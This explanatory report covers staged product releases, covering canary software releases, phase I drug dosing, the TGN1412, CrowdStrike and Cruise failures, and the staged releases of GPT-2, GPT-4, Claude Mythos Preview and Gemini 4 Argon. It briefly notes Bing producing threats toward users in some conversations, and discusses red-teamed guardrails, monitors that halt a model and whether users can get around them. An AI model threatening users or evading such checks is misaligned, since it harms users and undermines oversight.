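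Counting injuries is a sensible way to learn about deaths sooner, but it relies on injuries and deaths having similar causes. A car could avoid ordinary collisions very well and still make a rare mistake that kills someone. Waymo has tried to address this problem by simulating real fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

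### Canary releases

Software companies can run a first stage far more cheaply than drug companies can. In a *canary release*, engineers give a new version of a program to a small share of users, often 1% or less. They compare its crashes, errors and delays with those of a control group that still has the old version. If the new version does worse, they return everyone to the old one. Otherwise they give it to more users and compare again. Much of this is automatic, so a bad version may be in use for only minutes.

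Suppose a service has 10 million users, and a new version harms 1 user in 10,000 each day, perhaps by deleting their files. A full release would harm about 1,000 people a day. A canary release to 1% of users would reach 100,000 people and harm about 10 a day. If the engineers take two days to notice and roll back the update, the canary reduces the number of people harmed from about 2,000 to 20. They are also almost certain to see the problem, since the chance of a day with no harm in the canary group is about 1 in 22,000.

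A fault takes longer to notice if the old version also has it to a lesser degree. Suppose the old version deletes the files of 10 users a day in a control group of 100,000, and the new version deletes the files of 20 a day in a group of the same size. Daily counts that small fluctuate so much that one day's difference could well be chance. After a week the totals would be around 70 and 140, which is convincing evidence that the new version is worse. A company that moved on after an hour would probably miss the difference.

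Now suppose the new version has a much rarer fault that harms 1 user in 100 million each day. The canary would have a 99.9% chance of missing it in a day and a 97% chance of missing it in a month. After the full release, the fault would harm someone about every ten days, or 36 people a year. The company can probably tolerate that if the harm is a lost photo, but if it is a fire, the canary has only delayed the fault's discovery.

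The rule of three also shows why the size of the next stage matters. A clean stage with *n* exposures is consistent with a harm rate as high as 3/*n*. If the next stage has 100 times as many exposures, it could produce up to 300 harms without contradicting the earlier result. If it has only twice as many, the limit is 6. Expanding in several modest steps is therefore safer than expanding in one enormous step, provided that someone examines the results in between.

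### Raising the dose

A canary release exposes more and more people to the same hazard. Cancer researchers often do the reverse in phase I trials, keeping the groups tiny and raising the hazard itself. Their traditional method is the *3+3 design*:

1. Doctors give three patients a low dose, chosen from animal tests, and watch them for a fixed period, usually three or four weeks.
2. If none has a serious side effect, the next three patients get a higher dose.
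3. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. The trial moves up only if none of those three has a serious side effect.
4. If two or more patients at any dose do, the doctors stop raising it. They normally recommend the highest dose at which no more than one patient in six had a serious side effect.

Three patients are a very weak test. The approximation 3/*n* is inaccurate for such a small group, but the original equation gives a bound of 63% for *n* = 3. A dose that seriously harms half of all patients would pass about 17% of the time. It has a 12.5% chance of harming none of the first three, and a 4.7% chance of harming exactly one of them and then none of the next three.

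The design is tolerable because toxicity usually rises gradually with the dose. Doctors who raise the dose in small steps will probably see side effects before they reach a dangerous dose, and they can then treat the patient and stop the drug. The slow start-up of a nuclear reactor relies on the same kind of gradual change. But dose escalation can fail badly if a drug has little visible effect in animals and a violent one at the first human dose, as TGN1412 did in 2006. It also works less well for newer cancer drugs that patients take for months or years, since some side effects appear after the observation period. Statisticians generally prefer designs that combine the results from all the doses so far to designs that judge each dose by its own three or six patients.

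### When staging works

The rule of three assumes that every harm is counted. In practice, some harms appear after the stage has ended, and people miss others or blame them on something else. If only a fraction *d* of the harms are counted in time, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). In a trial of 3,000 people, if half the harms appear before the end and doctors recognise a fifth of those, *d* is 0.1. Recording no harms then leaves open a harm rate of up to 1 in 100, instead of 1 in 1,000. A trial of 300 people with perfect detection would give the same bound.

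A first stage can reveal a harm only if the harm appears before the stage ends. Doctors began prescribing the hormone DES to pregnant women in the 1940s, but researchers did not link it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters until 1971. No trial that ended at birth could have found this, however many women took part. A developer who expects delayed harms can lengthen the stage or look for early signs, such as precancerous cells, but both require some idea of what to look for.

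Someone also has to notice the harm and connect it to the technology. Robotaxis are a fairly good case because US companies have to report crashes, though they don't have to report their mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. Understanding AI notes that Tesla also redacts the descriptions of what happened from its crash reports. Even for Waymo, the IIHS researchers had to sort through crash descriptions by hand, and they warn in their study, *Rise of the machines*, that this will become unsustainable as fleets grow.

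Noticing a harm helps only if the developer can stop it. A software company can usually return users to an old version within minutes, but this does not restore files that the new version has deleted. Sometimes the fault also keeps the repair from arriving, as when CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 left computers unable to start properly. The limits on a stage can also fail. Understanding AI reports that in October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101 near San Francisco, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

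A small first stage also doesn't protect against a harm that would be catastrophic even at that scale. Testing a new painkiller on ten volunteers puts only those ten people at risk, but infecting ten volunteers with a new contagious virus could put everyone at risk, because the virus can spread beyond them. For hazards like this, the developer needs good evidence of safety from outside the trial before exposing anyone.

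Finally, the early stage has to resemble the later one. Drug trials often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, who may take the drug once it is on sale. Waymo's 271 million miles come from cities with little or no snow, and its crash comparison leaves out freeways. The total also combines miles from many versions of its software, so the latest version has driven far fewer. In July 2026 Waymo said it was preparing to go driverless in Denver, which gets a lot of snow. In each new city it starts with employees and later admits the public, so it does not rely entirely on its record elsewhere. In Houston it carried more than 100,000 people from an interest list between February and August 2026 before opening the service to everyone.

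Some harms exist only at a large scale. The rule of three treats each exposure as independent, but cars that run the same software or depend on the same network can all fail together. In early April 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese service Apollo Go appeared to shut down across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Ten cars stopping at once would cause a few traffic jams, and a company could run a fleet that size for years without learning what happens when a thousand stop.

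## What went wrong when other industries staged badly or not at all?

Drug companies, software companies and robotaxi operators all try out new products in stages, but this failed to protect people in a London drug trial in 2006, a worldwide computer outage in 2024 and a San Francisco robotaxi accident in 2023. Investigators reconstructed all three in enough detail to show where the checks between stages were missing or did not work.

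### The TGN1412 drug trial

In March 2006 the German company TeGenero was ready to test its new antibody, TGN1412, in people for the first time. The antibody activates T cells, a type of white blood cell, by binding to CD28, a receptor on their surface. In animals it had mainly multiplied the T cells that restrain the immune system. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight (mg/kg), and the company chose a starting dose of 0.1 mg/kg, 500 times lower.

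Parexel, a contract research company, ran the phase I trial in rented space at Northwick Park Hospital. It recruited eight healthy men, six to receive the drug and two salt water. On the morning of 13 March, staff started the infusions 10 minutes apart, so the last began about 70 minutes after the first. *Cytokine Storm in a Phase 1 Trial of the Anti-CD28 Monoclonal Antibody* (Suntharalingam, Perry and colleagues, 2006), written by the doctors who later took over the men's care, reports that severe headaches started 50 to 90 minutes after infusion. Most of the men had already had their dose before anyone could have noticed a problem.

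All six men who received the drug had a *cytokine storm*, in which immune cells flood the blood with signals that cause inflammation throughout the body. Within 16 hours they were critically ill, with damaged lungs and failing kidneys. Under the trial's protocol, blood samples went to an outside laboratory, so the staff did not have the results while they were deciding what to do. All six men survived, though one spent 21 days in intensive care. According to *Sentinel Dosing* (Bonate, Rogge and colleagues, 2025), all of them still had memory difficulties two years later, and one had needed finger amputations because of gangrene.

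The trial did not require staff to check how the first man reacted before dosing the second. This was normal at the time, because starting doses were usually hundreds of times lower than the doses animals had tolerated. If the first man had received the drug rather than the saline placebo, a two-hour wait would have revealed the reaction, which began within 90 minutes in everyone who got the drug.

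### Why the monkeys did not react

A large safety margin is useful only if the animals respond to the drug in roughly the way people do. The human cells that release cytokines in response to TGN1412 are mainly effector memory T cells, which form after an infection and respond quickly to later ones. In people these cells carry CD28, but in macaque monkeys they lose it as they mature. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* suggests that this is why the monkeys had no reaction. Laboratory mice and rats would have been no better, because their living conditions are too clean for them to develop these memory cells.

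The monkeys therefore lacked the drug's target on the cells that mattered most, and giving them a higher dose would not have helped. NIBSC, the British government laboratory that investigated the reaction, concluded that monkey studies would never have predicted it. Tests on human cells could also miss it. Science|Business' *Action needed from industry in wake of disastrous drug trial* reports that researchers could recreate the cytokine storm only with human cells fixed to a surface, as they are in the body's organs.

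### Choosing a dose from its effects

TeGenero calculated its starting dose by taking the highest dose that seemed safe in animals and reducing it. The alternative is to estimate the *minimum anticipated biological effect level* (MABEL), the lowest dose likely to have any measurable effect in people. Sims asks, "Why start with the highest dose you think is safe?" in *Calculation of the Minimum Anticipated Biological Effect Level (MABEL)*, a presentation that applies both methods to TGN1412.

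One way to estimate the MABEL is to calculate what share of the receptors a dose would occupy. For a 70 kg man, 0.1 mg/kg is 7 mg. In 2.5 litres of blood plasma, this gives a concentration of 18.7 nanomoles per litre (nM), of which about 17.8 nM remains free after some of the drug binds to CD28. The drug occupies half of the receptors when the free concentration is 1.88 nM, a figure called the dissociation constant, *K*. At a free concentration *C*, the share it occupies is:

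*C* / (*C* + *K*) = 17.8 / (17.8 + 1.88) ≈ 90%

The supposedly cautious first dose was therefore enough to bind nearly all the receptors. Sims notes that this may be acceptable for a drug that blocks a receptor, but for one that activates CD28 she suggests starting with a dose that binds less than 10% of them. That dose would have been about 0.001 mg/kg, a hundredth of what the men received.

| Basis for the dose | Dose (mg/kg) |
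|---|---|
| No harm seen in monkeys | 50 |
| Equivalent human dose, adjusted for body size | 16 |
| Equivalent human dose with the usual tenfold safety margin | 1.6 |
| **Dose the volunteers received** | **0.1** |
| Lowest dose expected to make human T cells multiply | About 0.003 |
| Dose expected to occupy about 10% of receptors | About 0.001 |

The T-cell estimate comes from a laboratory study of the mouse antibody from which TGN1412 was derived. It is rough because nobody knew how the two antibodies compared in strength. But the study appeared in 2003, three years before the trial, so TeGenero could have made a similar calculation. People have long disputed whether anyone could have foreseen the disaster. Bonate and colleagues report that official investigators called the reaction unpredictable, while most experts now regard it as a probable overdose by a sponsor that did not understand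 its own data. The exact reaction may well have been hard to predict, but TeGenero could have seen that the dose was high for a drug of this kind.

A MABEL dose makes only the first step safer. Sims points out that doctors still have to raise the dose until the drug has an effect, and that some drugs have little effect at one dose and a large effect at a slightly higher one. She suggests updating the predictions with data from each group of volunteers. Doctors could also split a dose over three days, giving 10%, then 30%, then 60%.

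### Sentinel dosing

In April 2006, the British government appointed an Expert Scientific Group, led by Gordon Duff, which issued its final report that December. The group initially advised giving the first dose of such drugs to only one person and waiting for any reaction, according to CORDIS's *Experts call for tighter safety procedures for human drug trials*. It also suggested that drugs affecting the immune system might be better tested first in patients with the relevant disease than in healthy volunteers. The final report, as quoted by Pharmaceutical Technology, recommended that starting doses for high-risk drugs "err on the side of caution". According to Applied Clinical Trials, the group also wanted independent experts to advise before high-risk trials are approved, and more sharing of unpublished results.

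Giving the drug to one volunteer before the others is now called *sentinel dosing*. European regulators recommended it in 2007 and expanded the recommendation in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017). Bonate and colleagues explain that when a trial includes a placebo, the guideline now calls for two sentinels, one on the drug and one on the placebo. A single sentinel might receive the placebo, and researchers would then learn nothing about the drug. They typically wait at least a day before dosing the other volunteers, and they should review all the data from one dose before giving anyone a higher one.

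The 2017 revision followed another disaster, in the French city of Rennes, where a trial of a drug called BIA 10-2474 killed a volunteer. Some volunteers fell ill, but only after taking the drug daily for five or six days, so a sentinel watched for one day would have seemed well.

Bonate and colleagues use this case to argue against requiring sentinels in every first human trial. If a reaction affects 1 person in 10, a single volunteer on the drug has only a 10% chance of revealing it, and six volunteers would still miss it about half the time. Serious reactions are also very rare in these trials. At one Pfizer-owned clinic, 11,028 healthy volunteers had 34 serious medical problems, 11 of them due to the drug they were testing. A sentinel will therefore almost always be fine, which may make researchers overconfident.

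They would keep sentinels for riskier drugs, such as those that work in a new way, have a steep dose response or lack a relevant animal model. TGN1412 would have qualified. A sentinel would still have been badly hurt, but the other five men would probably have been spared. Sentinel dosing works best against harms that appear quickly and affect nearly everyone who takes the drug. It is a weak test for other harms, so researchers still have to choose the first dose carefully.

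### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike, an American security company, makes software that monitors customers' computers for signs of attack. Part of it, called the sensor, runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. The sensor loads early in startup so that it can catch malware that also loads early. If it fails in the kernel, it can crash the computer, and the crash may recur at every restart.

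CrowdStrike released new versions of its sensor in stages. After extensive tests and a Microsoft certification programme, each version went to the company's own staff and early adopters, then to everyone else. Cautious customers could stay a version or two behind. But CrowdStrike also sent out small files called Rapid Response Content, which defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor should look for. It sent these to customers generally, without a canary release, and customers could not delay them.

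One reason for the difference was speed, since attackers keep changing their methods and a new detection rule does no good while it waits for approval. The other was how the company classified the files. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes the content as "configuration data; it is not code or a kernel driver". That is true, but the sensor's code still has to read the data, and a bad file can make that code fail.

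CrowdStrike introduced the fault in February 2024 with a new type of detection rule. Its definition had 21 fields, but the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The 12 automated test cases and the first few rules sent to customers all worked without trouble, because they had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard accepts any value, so the sensor never tried to read the missing one.

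On 19 July the company released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. A checking program approved the file because it was also written to expect 21 values from the sensor. The sensor then tried to read a value beyond the end of its list and crashed the computer. The Microsoft certification could not have caught this, because it covered the sensor only with the content files that existed at the time of testing.

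CrowdStrike's update crashed more than 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Vumetric's *CrowdStrike engages external experts, details causes of massive outage* (2024). The outage disrupted airlines, banks and hospitals. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online, but many organisations had to repair computers by hand because they could not stay on long enough to receive a corrected file.

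Almost any first stage would have caught the fault. It routinely crashed machines soon after they received the file, so a few dozen test computers would probably have been enough. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company could also have found the problem before sending the file to any customers by running the new rules in the sensor itself. Instead, it relied on the checking program and on earlier tests of the same type of rule.

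CrowdStrike corrected the number of values and made the sensor check that a value exists before reading it. It now tests every field without a wildcard, and every new rule before release. It also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code and its quality controls. The most important change for staging is that new content must pass a canary test and then move through successive "rings" of customers, with time between rings to check for crashes, false alarms and slow performance. If something goes wrong, the company can stop the release and roll it back.

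Customers can now choose when and where to install these updates. A hospital that waits a day for a new detection rule may be open to the attack it detects, while one that installs it immediately may be among the first to run a faulty update. This difficult choice becomes much easier if the first stage lasts only an hour or two, which would have been ample time to catch the fault in July 2024.

### The Cruise accident

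Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, expanded in steps. It began carrying passengers in San Francisco without a driver in September 2021 and began charging them in June 2022. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides, allowed it to charge for trips throughout the city at any hour. Cruise also needed a permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to operate cars without drivers.

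Less than two months later, on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian in downtown San Francisco, knocking her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car hit her too, stopped for a fraction of a second, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She was seriously injured.

General Motors and Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published the firm's findings along with an analysis of the accident by the engineering company Exponent. Exponent found that the car might not have been able to avoid hitting the woman, and that a human driver probably could not have either. But an attentive human would have known that something had happened and stopped to look.

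The car moved again because its software mistook the collision for a side impact. Just before impact, the laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, so the system misjudged where she was. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but a map error prevented the software from recognising this. It finally stopped because the software treated a difference in wheel speeds as a malfunction, not because it had detected a person underneath.

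Cruise described this as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving. By the rule of three, even a perfect record over that distance could not exclude a rate as high as one injured pedestrian every 1.7 million miles. The record was even less informative about this fault, because the fault would show up on the road only when a car hit someone low to the ground and in a position that confused its sensors, which almost never happened.

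### What Cruise told its regulators

A Cruise engineer messaged colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 the next morning. More than 100 employees knew before the company met regulators later that day, and the dragging was described in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue". But senior managers were preoccupied with news reports that blamed Cruise for the original collision, and they wanted people to know about the Nissan's part in it.

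Cruise's staff decided to play officials a 45-second video that included the dragging and answer any questions, without bringing it up themselves. In several meetings a poor internet connection froze or blanked the video. The officials did not ask about the dragging, which they may not have seen, and the staff said nothing. This is how the lawyers reconstructed the contacts with each agency:

| Agency | What happened on 3 October | When it saw or received the full video |
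|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator | Cruise tried to play the video over a poor connection | Received a copy within hours |
| California DMV | Cruise tried to play the video over a poor connection | Received a copy ten days later |
| CPUC | Cruise telephoned but did not mention the dragging | Received a copy on 19 October |
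| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | Cruise played the video successfully, and officials asked about the dragging | Saw it on 3 October |

The lawyers could not prove which video the DMV saw, and a CPUC analyst denied under oath that Cruise had offered to show her one during the call. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging, so a bad connection does not fully explain the omission. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing those reports, with little supervision from Cruise's own lawyers.

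Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators, noting that the company had sent NHTSA the full video on the same day. That is a fair point, but the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, added that the report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

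The DMV eventually learned about the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit for driverless operation but still let the company test cars with a human safety driver, in effect sending Cruise back to an earlier stage. In the three weeks between the accident and the suspension, driverless Cruise cars had continued to carry passengers without a fix for the fault.

Cruise then paused its driverless cars everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles to change how they respond to a collision. The chief executive and other senior managers resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024), and the company cut 24% of its workforce. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business after investing more than $10 billion in it.

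Quinn Emanuel recommended that a regulatory lawyer and a senior engineer or safety officer approve every accident report, and that Cruise promptly correct reports when it learned more. These rules are sensible, but they leave the company in control of the evidence. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits if it had reason to, but it depended on Cruise for the facts that would justify a suspension.

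### Why one remedy is not enough

In the TGN1412 case, the earlier tests on monkeys did not represent how humans would respond. CrowdStrike checked its code carefully before release but let content updates bypass those checks. Cruise withheld some of the information a regulator needed to decide whether the company could keep operating its cars.

These problems need different remedies. A canary release would have caught CrowdStrike's fault almost immediately, but it would probably have missed Cruise's, because the company's cars drove millions of miles before one dragged anyone. Fuller reporting would have let the DMV act sooner, but it would not have made the monkey results, which were accurate, a better guide to how the volunteers in London would react.

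## How have AI companies released models in stages?

In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model trained in four sizes, in stages. It published the smallest in February and the largest in November, and studied the effects in between. Since then, OpenAI and its main rivals have kept their strongest models on their own servers and widened access in stages. In 2026 the first outside users were often security teams, because the newest models had become very good at finding ways to break into computers.

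### GPT-2, one size at a time

GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs from a short prompt. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, impersonate others in emails or flood social media with abuse. Versions with more parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, generally wrote better, so the company released the weakest first. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI wanted to use its findings about the smaller models when deciding what to do with the larger ones.

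| Parameters | Released in 2019 | Credibility of its text, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | No score published |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

Between releases, OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. They found some discussion of misusing GPT-2, for example for spam and phishing, but no sign of anyone writing the code to do it, and the people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning. The monitoring provided useful evidence about amateurs but very little about governments or criminal gangs, which rarely plan in public. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged this gap.

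Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse of GPT-2 was at least feasible. They trained the model further on extremist writing by white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists, and found that it could produce propaganda for each ideology.

The credibility scores come from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University. They first showed people hand-picked fake news stories. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's stories credible about 66% of the time and those of the two larger models about 75% of the time, close to the result for real New York Times articles. A second study, which didn't use hand-picked stories, produced the scores in the table. The largest model had twice as many parameters as the next largest but scored only 0.19 points higher, and OpenAI gave this small gain as a reason to release it.

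But if a company compares each version only with the one before, it can overlook small increases that add up to a large one. The step from 355 million to 774 million parameters had added 0.65 points, and by November the larger version was already public and could not be recalled.

OpenAI also built a program to detect GPT-2's writing. It was right about 95% of the time on a test with equal numbers of human and machine texts, but that accuracy would be too low for a website where machine-written posts are rare. If a website received a million posts, 1% of them machine-written, and the detector made errors 5% of the time on both human and machine posts, it would catch 9,500 of the 10,000 machine-written posts but also flag 49,500 human ones. About five in six flagged posts would be written by humans. OpenAI estimated in August that a practical detector would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99%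 of the time. At 99.9%, only about one in eleven flagged posts would be written by a human.

The company also probed GPT-2 for some gender, racial and religious biases. It called these probes incomplete and published a summary of them with the model, mainly to warn users.

### Copies and critics

By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues describe a student in Munich who decided not to publish his copy after talking to other researchers, and students at Brown University who published theirs, partly to show that it was possible. The chipmaker Nvidia trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters that summer.

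Other groups had released larger language models by November, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The final gate therefore had little practical effect, because the public would have had models at least as large even if OpenAI had found something alarming and stopped.

Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger for publicity, and academics complained that they could not check results from a model they did not have. The developers of GROVER, a similar system for writing and detecting fake news, argued that releasing large models would help people defend against them. OpenAI's results partly support this, because detectors trained on text from the smaller models did worse on text from the larger ones. Defenders who had only the small models were therefore at a disadvantage. OpenAI had partly dealt with this in May by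 publishing text samples from all four model sizes.

### From size to access

The most useful evidence about GPT-2's largest version came from partners who tested it before its public release, and releasing the smaller versions could not have produced that evidence. OpenAI gave these partners the model under a legal agreement or let them generate text with it through a secure interface.

OpenAI turned private access into a product with GPT-3. In June 2020 it began letting approved applicants use the model through an API, while keeping the model's 175 billion weights on its own servers. It reviewed customers' products before they went live and could cut off anyone who broke its rules. In November 2021 it dropped the waiting list for people in the countries it served.

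Seven months before the API opened, Solaiman and colleagues warned that an easy public interface for producing text in bulk could let unskilled people misuse a language model. An interface does lower the skill required, but it also lets the company see what people ask the model to do, which OpenAI could not do once people had downloaded GPT-2.

OpenAI released GPT-4 in stages by feature as well as by user. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests and asked more than 50 outside experts to look for problems in areas such as cybersecurity and biology. The first public version accepted only text. GPT-4 could also interpret pictures, but OpenAI first tried that feature with one partner, Be My Eyes, an app for blind people, and gave it to paying customers about six months later.

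OpenAI's careful staging of GPT-4's release did not bind its partner Microsoft, which had already put an early version of the model into its Bing search engine. In February 2023, a month before that release, Bing produced threats or declarations of love in some long conversations.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to make generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model showed that AI could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, Anthropic had used it to find thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs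 use to play video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

A skill like this is hard to limit to defensive use, because defenders and attackers both start by finding the flaw. Anthropic did not have safeguards that would detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it wanted them in place before it offered such a model widely.

Anthropic therefore gave the model to defenders first, through Project Glasswing. The 11 launch partners were four technology companies (Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon's cloud business), three makers of chips and network equipment (Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom), the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic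 promised them up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software, much of which depends on volunteers.

Glasswing's main purpose was to repair the world's software before other companies had similar models, so it could succeed even if Anthropic learned nothing new about Mythos Preview. In the first stage of a drug trial, by contrast, the main purpose is to learn about the drug.

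Anthropic said it would launch new safeguards with a different model, a forthcoming version of Claude Opus that posed less risk, so it could learn about them and improve them there. This order is sensible because a failure would do less damage. But safeguards that hold on the weaker model may not hold on the stronger one, so the results can only partly show whether they will work there.

On 2 June, Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. New members had to meet security requirements before they got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their software could affect more than 100 million people.

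It also said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other AI developer had safeguards strong enough for general release. The expansion therefore widened the existing stage without moving to general release. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, the company continued to limit the Mythos models that followed to vetted organisations. For a time, it had to suspend Mythos 5 altogether under a US government order.

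In October Anthropic moved to a more graduated system, in which security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer automatic blocks on security work. Glasswing's members move to a level called Specialized Access.

### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI argued for a wider first stage. In the month that Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) criticised the idea of limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", though it did not name Anthropic. It argued that criminals were already using weaker models, that attackers would not wait, and that many of the organisations most in need of help were small.

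OpenAI's alternative, Trusted Access for Cyber, has several tiers, ranging from ordinary users who want to make their own code safer to organisations that can protect many others. For models that are more powerful or refuse less, OpenAI requires more of the user, such as proof of identity, legal promises about use, basic security standards and closer monitoring. It can also lower a user's tier, cut their quota or remove their access if it detects abuse.

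Small hospitals, school districts and water utilities often lack the staff to run such a model themselves. OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies and government-backed programmes, and to extend access to federal, state and local agencies.

The tiers replace one large access decision with several smaller ones, so OpenAI can test a user's trustworthiness at one level before granting the next. But good behaviour at a low tier does little to rule out a patient attacker, who has reason to behave well until he gets the access he wants. OpenAI also found it hard to keep access broad, and two months later it launched GPT-5.6 Sol with only about 20 government-approved partners, though the tiers remained part of its approach before the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

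### Gemini 4 Argon

Google has restricted access to a series of smaller models. In July 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced that only governments and trusted partners would get 3.5 Flash Cyber, a model specialised in finding and fixing flaws. In early September, Google opened the Fairwind Program, which gives defenders such as governments, hospitals and telephone companies early access to its models, beginning with the newer 3.8 Flash Cyber.

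Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September. *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that outside Google only Fairwind's members could use it. By then Fairwind had more than 650 member organisations, over ten times as many as Anthropic had started with in April. Google said that releasing a model this capable "requires a phased approach".

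Google made two versions of Gemini 4 Argon. Fairwind members and Google's own teams would get one without the guardrails that block help with hacking, while everyone else would have to wait for a version that has them (Zorz, 2026, *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws*). Google said it was still strengthening its safeguards against cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and adjusting them in response to early testers' feedback. Internal and external red teams had tested these safeguards, and separate monitors could stop the model if it went too far.

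After a short wait, Google's chief AI architect, Kavukcuoglu (2026), announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Using the model in the Gemini app required a paid subscription, either AI Pro or the more expensive AI Ultra, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app* (2026). Oberoi (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here*, adds that subscribers could also use it in Google's search engine. In September, Google had planned to start with Ultra subscribers and paying API customers.

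| Programme | First outside users | Wider access |
|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April 2026 | About 50 organisations | About 150 more in June, and three levels of access for security professionals in October |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, as of April 2026 | Approved users in several tiers | Planned for more government bodies, small infrastructure providers and allied countries |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | More than 650 Fairwind members | Paying developers and subscribers after 13 days |

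Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for software flaws, normally gives developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Thirteen days is also short for research, since Solaiman found that serious study of a model's effects on society generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

Google's plan is easier to justify if the guardrails work. Defenders with the unrestricted version would keep an advantage after 13 October, because the public version would refuse to help attackers. If people can get around the guardrails, that advantage lasted less than two weeks. Either way, the delay gave Google some time to learn from testers' complaints and fix obvious faults, as a software company does in a canary release.

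### Does the head start help?

The best evidence for limiting access to Mythos Preview is the list of software flaws it found. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April without good safeguards, attackers could have found many of the same flaws, and the software's developers would have had no warning. By the time Anthropic announced the model, the developers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had fixed the flaws that it described publicly.

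After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the developer privately, write a repair and get users to install it. Anthropic said in June that this work had become the bottleneck. It gave the number of serious flaws found but not the number repaired, which would be a much better measure of whether the head start was working.

If defenders find 1,000 flaws a week and can repair 600, they will have a backlog of 4,000 known flaws after ten weeks. Giving the model to more organisations makes the backlog longer, unless they also bring people who can do the repairs. Anthropic seems to have recognised this, because it planned to shift its support gradually from finding flaws to fixing them. Many of its partners were also using Mythos Preview to write the repairs.

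Publishing a fix can also show attackers where the flaw was, which puts anyone slow to update in more danger than before. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, urges every business that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. Most of those businesses were not in any AI company's programme. They depend on the partners to fix shared software quickly and on their own staff to install the fixes.

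Defenders may need a new head start with each large improvement in models, because a stronger model can find flaws in software they have just checked with a weaker one. Google said that Argon had found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that exposed sensitive personal information in software used by hospitals around the world.

### Who gets in, and who might get in anyway

Limited access also has commercial effects. A small security firm without Mythos Preview has to compete with the two large firms among Glasswing's launch partners. Google's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes Fairwind as available to selected Google Cloud customers, government agencies and security partners, so a business that uses another cloud provider may have had a harder time getting access.

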